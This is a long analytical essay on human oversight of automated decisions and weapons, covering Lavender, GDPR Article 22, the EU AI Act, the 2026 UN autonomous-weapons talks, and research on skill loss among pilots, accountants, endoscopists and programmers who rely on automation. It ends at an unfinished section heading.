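In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for assassination. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, told him that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army approved its use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90% of the time. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human". According to the report, officers mainly checked that the target was male, since the militant groups did not use women in these roles.

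The army denied this account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to establish that an attack would be lawful.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. The officers were anonymous and may have described only their own units, while the army had an obvious interest in the answer. Both sides agree that people approved the targets, but they disagree about what those people examined. Records of how long each review took and how many targets reviewers rejected would be much better evidence than either side's description.

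If the officers were right, the review could do little. If the system had marked a civilian man because he had inherited a militant's old telephone, even a careful check that he was male would not have revealed the mistake. But the system might still meet the tracing condition, because the commanders reportedly knew its error rate when they approved it. Someone can therefore be answerable for a policy even when nobody judges the individual cases.

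### When a score becomes the decision

European law has a similar problem with nominal reviewers. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put her case and contest the result.

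The word "solely" creates a loophole. A bank could have an employee click "approve" on every refusal and claim that no decision was solely automated. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice closed another gap with its ruling in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA told her only in general terms how its scores worked, and argued that it supplied information while its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender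 "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer to her under Article 22. SCHUFA would have said it decided nothing, and the lender, which did decide, could not have explained the score.

The court in this ruling considered what actually determined the outcome, even though a person formally made the decision. An American court was more trusting in 2016. A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, citing his scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. As *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) recounts, the state's supreme court allowed this because the score had not been "determinative". The judge had explained that other factors supported the sentence, and future judges would receive a written warning about the tool's shortcomings. But a judge can almost always find another factor that supports the same conclusion as the score, and she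 may not know how much the score influenced her.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, and a minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The provisions, in force since February 2026, allow more automated decisions than the old rule did, provided that organisations inform the people affected and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

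The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

These rules protect a reviewer's authority better than her skill. The benefits officer would probably fail the European guidelines' test once she had only five minutes and needed to justify every departure from the score. A new officer with plenty of time and full authority might pass, even if she had never decided a case without the tool. The guidelines require competence, but neither they nor the British Act requires employers to provide the practice it depends on. The laws also give organisations a reason to keep a person in the process for appearances, since the rules for automated decisions don't apply to those with meaningful human involvement.

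### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes into more detail about the people who oversee a system. Its oversight requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for deciding who receives public benefits. Article 14 has five paragraphs, summarised below.

1. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.
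3. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. Providers may build them into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.
4. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.
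5. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

The fourth paragraph names automation bias, which is unusual in a statute. It requires providers to enable people to "remain aware" of the bias, which is different from preventing it. A software company might argue that a warning on the screen is enough. Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, has collected evidence that people often cannot perform the oversight such rules assign to them.

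Article 26 also requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This does more for skill than anything in Article 14. A department that assigned oversight to a beginner who could not recognise a bad recommendation would have trouble showing that it had complied. But the Act does not specify the training, which could be an hour of slides or a month of supervised casework. It also does not say how the department should measure competence, or whether officers must sometimes decide cases without the tool to maintain their skill.

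*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by its results, as a deliberate activity that makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer can intervene only if she understands that something is wrong and has the power to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, an arrangement others have called a moral crumple zone.

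They also separate three tasks that Article 14 does not distinguish. An overseer may have to take over when a system fails, detect individual mistakes, or combine her judgment with the machine's output so that the two together do better than either alone. They consider each task more demanding than the one before. For instance, a benefits officer might be able to process files by hand during a power cut but unable to tell which of the tool's confident recommendations are wrong.

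None of these duties yet applies to most high-risk systems. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as benefits and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Regulators therefore have no record of interpreting "effectively overseen". The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover weapons.

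### American weapons policy

In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop for each attack. American diplomats have defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

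The directive covers skill in more detail than its main phrase suggests. It requires realistic weapons tests and displays that trained operators can easily understand. Commanders and operators must also be trained in how the weapon's autonomy works in realistic conditions and where it fails. A crew with such training might have had more reason to doubt the symbol that represented the Tornado. But this training teaches people to understand the weapon, which is different from maintaining their ability to choose targets without it.

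It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. Supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt, and the exemption would probably cover Patriot's automatic mode.

The text may soon change. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported that President Trump had signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September.

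### The UN talks of 2026

The UN experts spent three years on a text that could become the basis of a treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records a draft that had dropped the word "meaningful" and called instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack, where and for how long it can operate, and how many attacks it can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's intervention, and its users should be able to deactivate it in time. The draft was concerned with more than the presence of operators, as it also called for training them and reducing automation bias.

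The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after heavy cuts on the last day. The report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, as Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) notes. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that the US and Russian delegations also removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

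The cuts matter because they removed requirements that human control depends on. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had urged states to keep the requirements for testing, predictability and reliability. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called them "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". If a weapon is unpredictable, the only judgment a commander can make is whether to risk using it.

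The treaty's members considered the report at a review conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating binding rules. The members instead agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, and left open whether it would be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the conference settled on "develop".

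Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. Her optimism has some basis, because the month before, 163 states had supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains, so any member can block an agreement. For now, the strongest duties to keep people in control of weapons come from general laws of war and each country's own policy.

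### Whether the phrase is too vague to bind

The UN talks support the complaint that states can accept human control because it commits them to so little. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that human control was important for obeying the law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

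The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed in 2016 that many people endorsed meaningful human control, but there was little agreement on what it required. She suggested that existing humanitarian law should set the minimum requirements, so that nobody could use the new phrase to justify weaker protection for civilians.

Defenders can reply that many vague legal standards work. Drivers must take "reasonable care", and no statute lists everything this involves. Courts decide case by case, and drivers gradually learn what to expect. The same has started to happen with automated decisions, because the SCHUFA ruling made it much harder for a company to claim that it supplies only a number.

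This is a good reply in countries and areas of law where someone can sue. It is much weaker for weapons, because the people they harm can rarely take the designers or commanders to court, and armies keep most of the evidence secret. A weapons treaty would therefore need more detail than a data protection law.

The experts' report is precise about groups of targets. Their chair explained that if personnel themselves choose a particular enemy formation, the weapon's attack on it can fall outside the report's definition of an autonomous weapon. If they choose only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which objects to attack, it falls within the definition. The ICRC's equally specific proposals would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That limit would exclude a civilian bus that an army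 uses to carry troops in the morning and returns to ordinary service by the afternoon. A weapon sent to destroy the bus might not detect the change.

### Control before the moment of action

Another objection is that campaigners focus on the wrong person. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied military targeting, pointed out in 2019 that a pilot may drop a guided bomb on coordinates without seeing the target. By then, planners, analysts and lawyers have made most of the judgments. A rule that requires control by the last person in the chain could therefore leave out the people whose decisions matter most.

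*Supervising Automated Decisions* makes a stronger version of this argument. Supervision can help ensure that a tool is fit for its purpose, but it cannot make up for using one that isn't. If a judge cannot see the reasons for a software prediction, she does not know how much weight to give it, however attentive she is. Suppose a defendant's score is high partly because he had trouble finding work. A judge who already knows about his unemployment may count it twice, once in the score and again in her own reasoning. The chapter proposes keeping such tools out of use until someone can show that they take the right considerations into account in the right way.

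Defenders of meaningful human control can accept most of this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately included designers in both their conditions. Gaube and colleagues propose several layers of oversight, in which some people check individual outputs, others look for patterns across many cases, and others enforce the rules. For example, a radiologist could correct one report while a colleague noticed that the software had become less accurate since the hospital replaced its scanner.

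But good design does not remove the need for judgment later, because people may use a tool for something its designer never intended. The same chapter gives the example of the Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire that Lynn Webster published in 2005 to help doctors identify patients who needed closer observation while taking opioids. Some doctors used high scores to refuse or withdraw treatment. This harmed women in severe pain, who could score higher if they had been sexually abused as children. A doctor who considered the individual patient could have prevented this misuse, which Webster could not do as the tool's designer.

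Moving control to the designers would also give a few engineers and officials practice at deciding what a system should do, while the people who use it would get less. Taylor's planning office shifted skill in the same way. A rule that protected only design decisions might produce good systems, but it would not preserve anyone's ability to judge a case when the system was wrong.

### When there is no time

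The hardest objection to human review is that it may be too slow. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and an army that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't. At that speed, requiring a person to confirm each shot would either make the defence useless or make their approval a formality.

The usual reply is that people can exercise their control earlier. A captain can let the ship's guns fire automatically for the next hour, but only at objects that move faster than any civilian aircraft and only on the side facing the enemy. She doesn't decide whether to fire at each missile, but she has judged what the guns are likely to encounter. The limits on targets, time and area in the December 2025 draft have this purpose. Wood and Rebera's commander did something similar when she let an opaque system handle missiles and drones but not other targets.

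Commanders' choices also sometimes leave too little time for review. According to IANS, The Washington Post reported that the American military used an AI chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. One person reviewing them all in that time would have had less than a minute and a half for each. With fifty people reviewing at any one time, each target could have received more than an hour. The software increased the number of targets, but commanders decided how many reviewers to assign and whether every target had to be attacked that day.

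Control exercised in advance still requires someone who can set sensible limits. The captain needs to know how missiles and aircraft behave, how crowded the sky will be, and what tends to cause targeting errors. An officer who once tracked targets herself may have learned this from experience, but her successors may only ever have watched the system do it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats users' "functional understanding" of a weapon as a key part of meaningful control, but does not explain how her successors would acquire an understanding like hers.

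## Do people lose skill when a machine does the task?

The concern about officers who have only ever watched a system work also applies to civilian jobs. In a 2026 survey of American health workers, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Researchers have looked for such losses in pilots, accountants, doctors and programmers, with mixed results.

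### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the standard account of how automation erodes skill. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a plant because they think operators are slow and unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. Operators are left with the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Those failures are the hardest part of the job, and automation has removed the ordinary work that used to prepare operators for them.

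Bainbridge argued that an expert operator who has spent years watching automatic controls may perform like a beginner when he takes over. To raise the temperature of a tank, an experienced operator makes a few small adjustments, and the temperature climbs smoothly to the new level. A beginner turns the heat up too far and then down too far, so the temperature swings around the target. When the expert sees such swings after taking over, he can't easily tell whether they come from the original fault or his own clumsiness.

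She expected operators' thinking to suffer as well. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and classroom teaching can't replace learning how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing in the last hour. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to respond to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

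Bainbridge noticed that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, so the systems were "riding on their skills". Nobody could expect later generations of operators to have those skills. At one plant, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value being able to do the job, though running the process manually would also have given them some practice.

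Her paper explains why skill might fade but doesn't measure how quickly. It also implies that a more reliable system could make the problem worse, since people would take over less often. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own. They argue that people who supervise agents for long periods lose some of the critical thinking that supervision requires. Theirs is a position paper, so it relies on the studies they cite rather than a new experiment.

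### Pilots and accountants

For "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit" (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation each could use, graded their flying, and asked them what they were thinking about. Most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble working out their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

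This supports Bainbridge's worry about thinking skills more than her worry about manual control. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier results for the same pilots, so they couldn't show that anyone had got worse. Some of the pilots may always have been weak at navigating without a map.

Pilots do seem to lose some precision when flying by hand. In "Flying the Needles" (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible, because a pilot can fly well enough to satisfy an examiner and still be less precise than before. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also differ in other ways, though, so practice may not explain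 the whole gap.

Writers on automation often cite the loss of Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to take over. The aircraft was still flyable, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

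The accident fits Bainbridge's description, since a rare failure suddenly left the two co-pilots with a task they hardly ever performed. It is weaker evidence that they had lost a skill. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so the co-pilots may never have learned to fly by hand at that height, which would make this a case of never-skilling. The aircraft also gave them misleading signals. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

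Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a firm whose accountants had used automated software that did not use AI for more than a decade. Scientific American reports that when the firm withdrew the software, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Nobody had much reason to notice this while the software was working.

The finding is more convincing because the accountants did real work rather than a laboratory exercise. But the study covered only one firm, had no similar firm for comparison, and did not test the accountants before the software arrived. It is therefore hard to say how much each of them had once known, or how long they would have remembered it without the software.

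### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for growths called adenomas. Some adenomas turn into cancer, so removing them prevents it. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools analyse the video during the examination and mark suspicious tissue on the screen.

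Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial, so the equipment switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

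Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the old rate they would have found them in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true drop could be small. Doctors worry most about advanced adenomas, and the number of these per examination hardly changed.

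A before-and-after comparison can show that something changed, but not what caused it. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62. Across both periods, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the older group's share fell from 60% to 45%, for example, the detection rate would drop from about 27% to 24% even if the doctors were just as good. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall. They also noted that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so one might have expected the rate to rise. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

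The doctors' workload changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for adenomas. If doctors hurried, the fall may have been due to a lack of time, which judgment also requires, and not to the AI or a loss of skill.

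The two groups of unassisted examinations were also selected differently. Every examination was unassisted before the clinics introduced the AI, but afterwards only those on AI-off days were. The equipment switched the AI on and off automatically, so a doctor could not turn it on for a difficult patient. A clinic that knew the schedule could still have booked such patients on AI days, although there is no evidence that any did.

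The results from the AI days suggest that the patients may have changed, and perhaps fewer of the later ones had adenomas. With AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the old rate of 28.4%, though this difference could easily be chance. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the patients were alike in both periods and AI helped as much as usual, the rate on AI days should have been well above 28.4%.

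Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. In the last three months of their study, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. But the doctors' unaided rate had been 28.4% before AI was introduced, and if AI lowered it, patients were better off before it arrived. Any trial that compares the same doctors working with AI on some days and without it on others could exaggerate the benefit in the same way. This possibility is important, but it depends on AI having caused the fall.

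Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest starting rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points, and the other two fell less. Most importantly, the study had no centres that went without AI over the same six months. A similar fall there would have shown that the tool was not the cause.

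Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) reported that Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The researchers had told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", but they later became more cautious. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, they called the study hypothesis-generating and said that better trials had to determine whether the effect was genuine.

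### Attempts to find the effect elsewhere

Norwegian researchers tested doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The team counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is quicker to record than the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory result, but it depends on doctors' estimates of size.

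| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before receiving it. This is evidence against lasting harm, but a fairly large loss is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and some doctors disliked the tool's alarm sound. If the experienced doctors mostly ignored the tool, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

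The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling might disappear after doctors stop using the tool. Such a recovery might not show up in their averages, because a doctor who did badly for two weeks and then improved might look unchanged over several months.

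In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at a Japanese hospital for a longer period, from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half the examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it. The doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who had started with high rates seemed to improve. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, so even with a steady rate, using AI could have kept them from improving more.

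Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the doctors in the Japanese data had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They worried that the tool may have drawn the doctors' attention to small growths and away from dangerous ones. The Japanese researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to help much in finding them. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. That is plausible, but the same differences could have affected the detection rates, which weakens the researchers' reassuring result.

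*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The Norwegian and Japanese studies didn't repeat that study's design, so their results don't refute it, but they make it harder to treat a six-point loss as the normal effect of AI.

### Lost ability or less effort

Even if AI did cause the fall in Poland, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had decades of practice, and about three months seems a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have looked less carefully on days when they worked without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something like this, writing that doctors who over-rely on such tools may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without them.

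Two experiments make it plausible that doctors lose skill when a machine helps with the task. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI to help them. In the other, people reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected computer support. Both concern attention while a tool is running or about to run, so they don't show that doctors remain less attentive when they know they are working without one.

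*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Microsoft Research and Hank Lee, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. The workers said that generative AI made tasks seem easier. They spent more of their effort gathering and combining the AI's answers and left more of the problem-solving to the system. The survey isn't evidence of lost skill, because a task can feel easier with AI to people who could still do it just as well unaided.

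van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, propose a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. If the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less attention on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This need not harm patients, they argue, unless the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. It is a reasonable hypothesis, but the Polish researchers did not measure whether doctors had become better at anything else.

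A missed adenoma harms the patient just as much whether the doctor was inattentive or had lost the ability to spot it. The difference matters to the hospital, because an inattentive doctor might recover within days of a reminder, while one who had lost the ability would need retraining. The accountants are a better example of lost ability, since they had forgotten how to do the tasks. The pilots fall between the doctors and the accountants, because those who navigated worst had also paid the least attention to the automation.

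### Skills people never gain

Beginners may use AI before they have any skill to lose. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this in a randomised trial with 52 software engineers ("How AI Impacts Skill Formation", 2026). The engineers completed a short programming task with a code library that was new to them. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned.

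The engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. According to Scientific American, the AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work. They had finished the task only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The researchers assigned the assistant at random, so differences between the engineers are unlikely to explain the gap. This makes the study stronger causal evidence than the Polish one. But it measured how well engineers learned a library that none of them knew, rather than whether they lost skills they already had. The quiz came straight after a single short task, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library. The paper was also a preprint, which other researchers had not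 yet formally reviewed.

Scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 65% or more. Those who left most of the work to it scored below 40%. But the engineers chose these approaches themselves, and each group contained only a few people. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious, and might have learned more even without an assistant.

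Anthropic sells the kind of product it was studying, so it would have little reason to exaggerate the gap on the quiz, which makes AI assistants look bad for learning. The finding that some uses preserve learning is more convenient for the company. It is also less certain, because nobody assigned those uses at random.

Some evidence from trainee doctors suggests that AI can instead help people build skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI had better quality measures in their later work than doctors who had learned without it. An AI that marks a growth on the screen may teach a beginner what to look for, much as a supervisor would by pointing at it. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account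 for the result.

The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors are harder to interpret. Their raw detection rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after it, mainly because three doctors with lower rates performed few examinations in the last period. The other four found polyps in almost the same share of patients before (37.5%) and after (38.8%). Doctors early in their careers might have been expected to improve, since the last examinations took place on average well over a year after the first. But Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 examinations, so these doctors may already have learned most of what they were going to learn. Without similar trainees who never had AI, it isn't possible to tell whether using AI kept them from improving.

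Beginners can also miss out on teaching when somebody else uses the tool. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that AI often helps senior engineers work faster and better but can harm their juniors, who benefit from working with experts. A senior engineer who used to give a junior the simple parts of a project and correct his work might now give those parts to an AI. The junior would lose the practice and the corrections, even if he never used the AI himself.

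### Practice as a remedy

Bainbridge's main remedy was practice. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, and that if this was "laughable", the plant should provide a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process normally behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn quick reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. Plants with the most reliable automation might therefore need to spend the most on training.

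The French investigators recommended similar training after the Air France crash, including regular practice in flying by hand and recovering from stalls at high altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results indirectly support this recommendation, because pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely. But Casner's pilots mostly had trouble with the mental tasks, so they would need to practise working out where they were. An hour of steering by hand with the map display still on might not train that skill.

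Several doctors have proposed sessions without AI. In a commentary on the Polish study that The Decoder summarised, Omer Ahmad of University College London recommended regular practice without the tool and guidelines for monitoring performance. Van de Sande and colleagues also proposed that hospitals measure doctors' results with and without AI separately, so that good assisted results could not hide a decline in unassisted ones. In another letter in the same issue, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggested sessions without AI and formal competence tests for trainees.

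The evidence for AI-off sessions is weak, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that they work. After the tool arrived, its doctors still did about 47% of their examinations without it. If AI damaged their skills anyway, then routine work without the tool was not enough to protect them. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, but their unassisted rate did not fall, so something else must explain why the results differ. Deliberate practice might work better than ordinary AI-off days if someone reviewed the video afterwards and showed the doctor what she had missed. None of these studies compared doctors who had such sessions with doctors who did not.

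Another option is to teach people the task before giving them the tool. The Anthropic trial offers some support for this, because the engineers without an assistant learned more. All the Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and the less experienced ones later benefited from AI without a measurable loss of skill. But neither study compared people who learned first without AI and then with it to people who did the reverse. Orzeszko and colleagues' result suggests that making trainees wait could even deprive them of useful help.

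Some proposals would change the work or the tool instead. Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing, making people think before they can rely on a recommendation. For example, an officer might have to record her own decision before the score appeared. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building pauses into the software, rotating supervisors, and having employers take steps to preserve people's knowledge of the task. These measures might keep people thinking while they use a tool, but they might still lose the ability to work without it.

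### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would assign access to AI at random and keep some hospitals without it for several years. American hospitals have already done part of this, so it is feasible. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) studied AI tools that the Veterans Health Administration gave to randomly selected hospitals. Between October 2022 and February 2023, 42 hospitals received the tools, and 97 others served as controls (GI & Hepatology News, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies, and detection improved where the tools were available (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). To learn about deskilling, researchers would also need to test the doctors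 in both groups without the tools.

Those tests should begin before hospitals adopt the tools. Suppose unaided detection later falls from 28% to 23% in hospitals with AI, and from 28% to 26% in hospitals without it. Two of the five points would reflect a change that affected all the hospitals, such as a shift toward younger patients, and the AI would account for the other three. Estimating a difference that small would take thousands of examinations at each stage. Researchers could make the comparison more precise by also showing every doctor the same recorded examinations, although spotting a growth in a video is easier than steering the camera to it.

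The researchers should then take the tools away from some of the doctors and test them again after a day, a week and several months. If detection recovered within a few days, the doctors had probably been paying less attention. A slow recovery would suggest that they had to relearn something. The researchers could also give some of these doctors reviewed practice sessions during this period to test whether practice helps detection recover.

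To study never-skilling as well, the researchers would have to include trainees and randomly choose which ones learned with AI. Training programmes may need to start such a study soon, while there are still supervisors who can teach the other trainees without AI.

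## Does a person who reviews a machine's output still judge?

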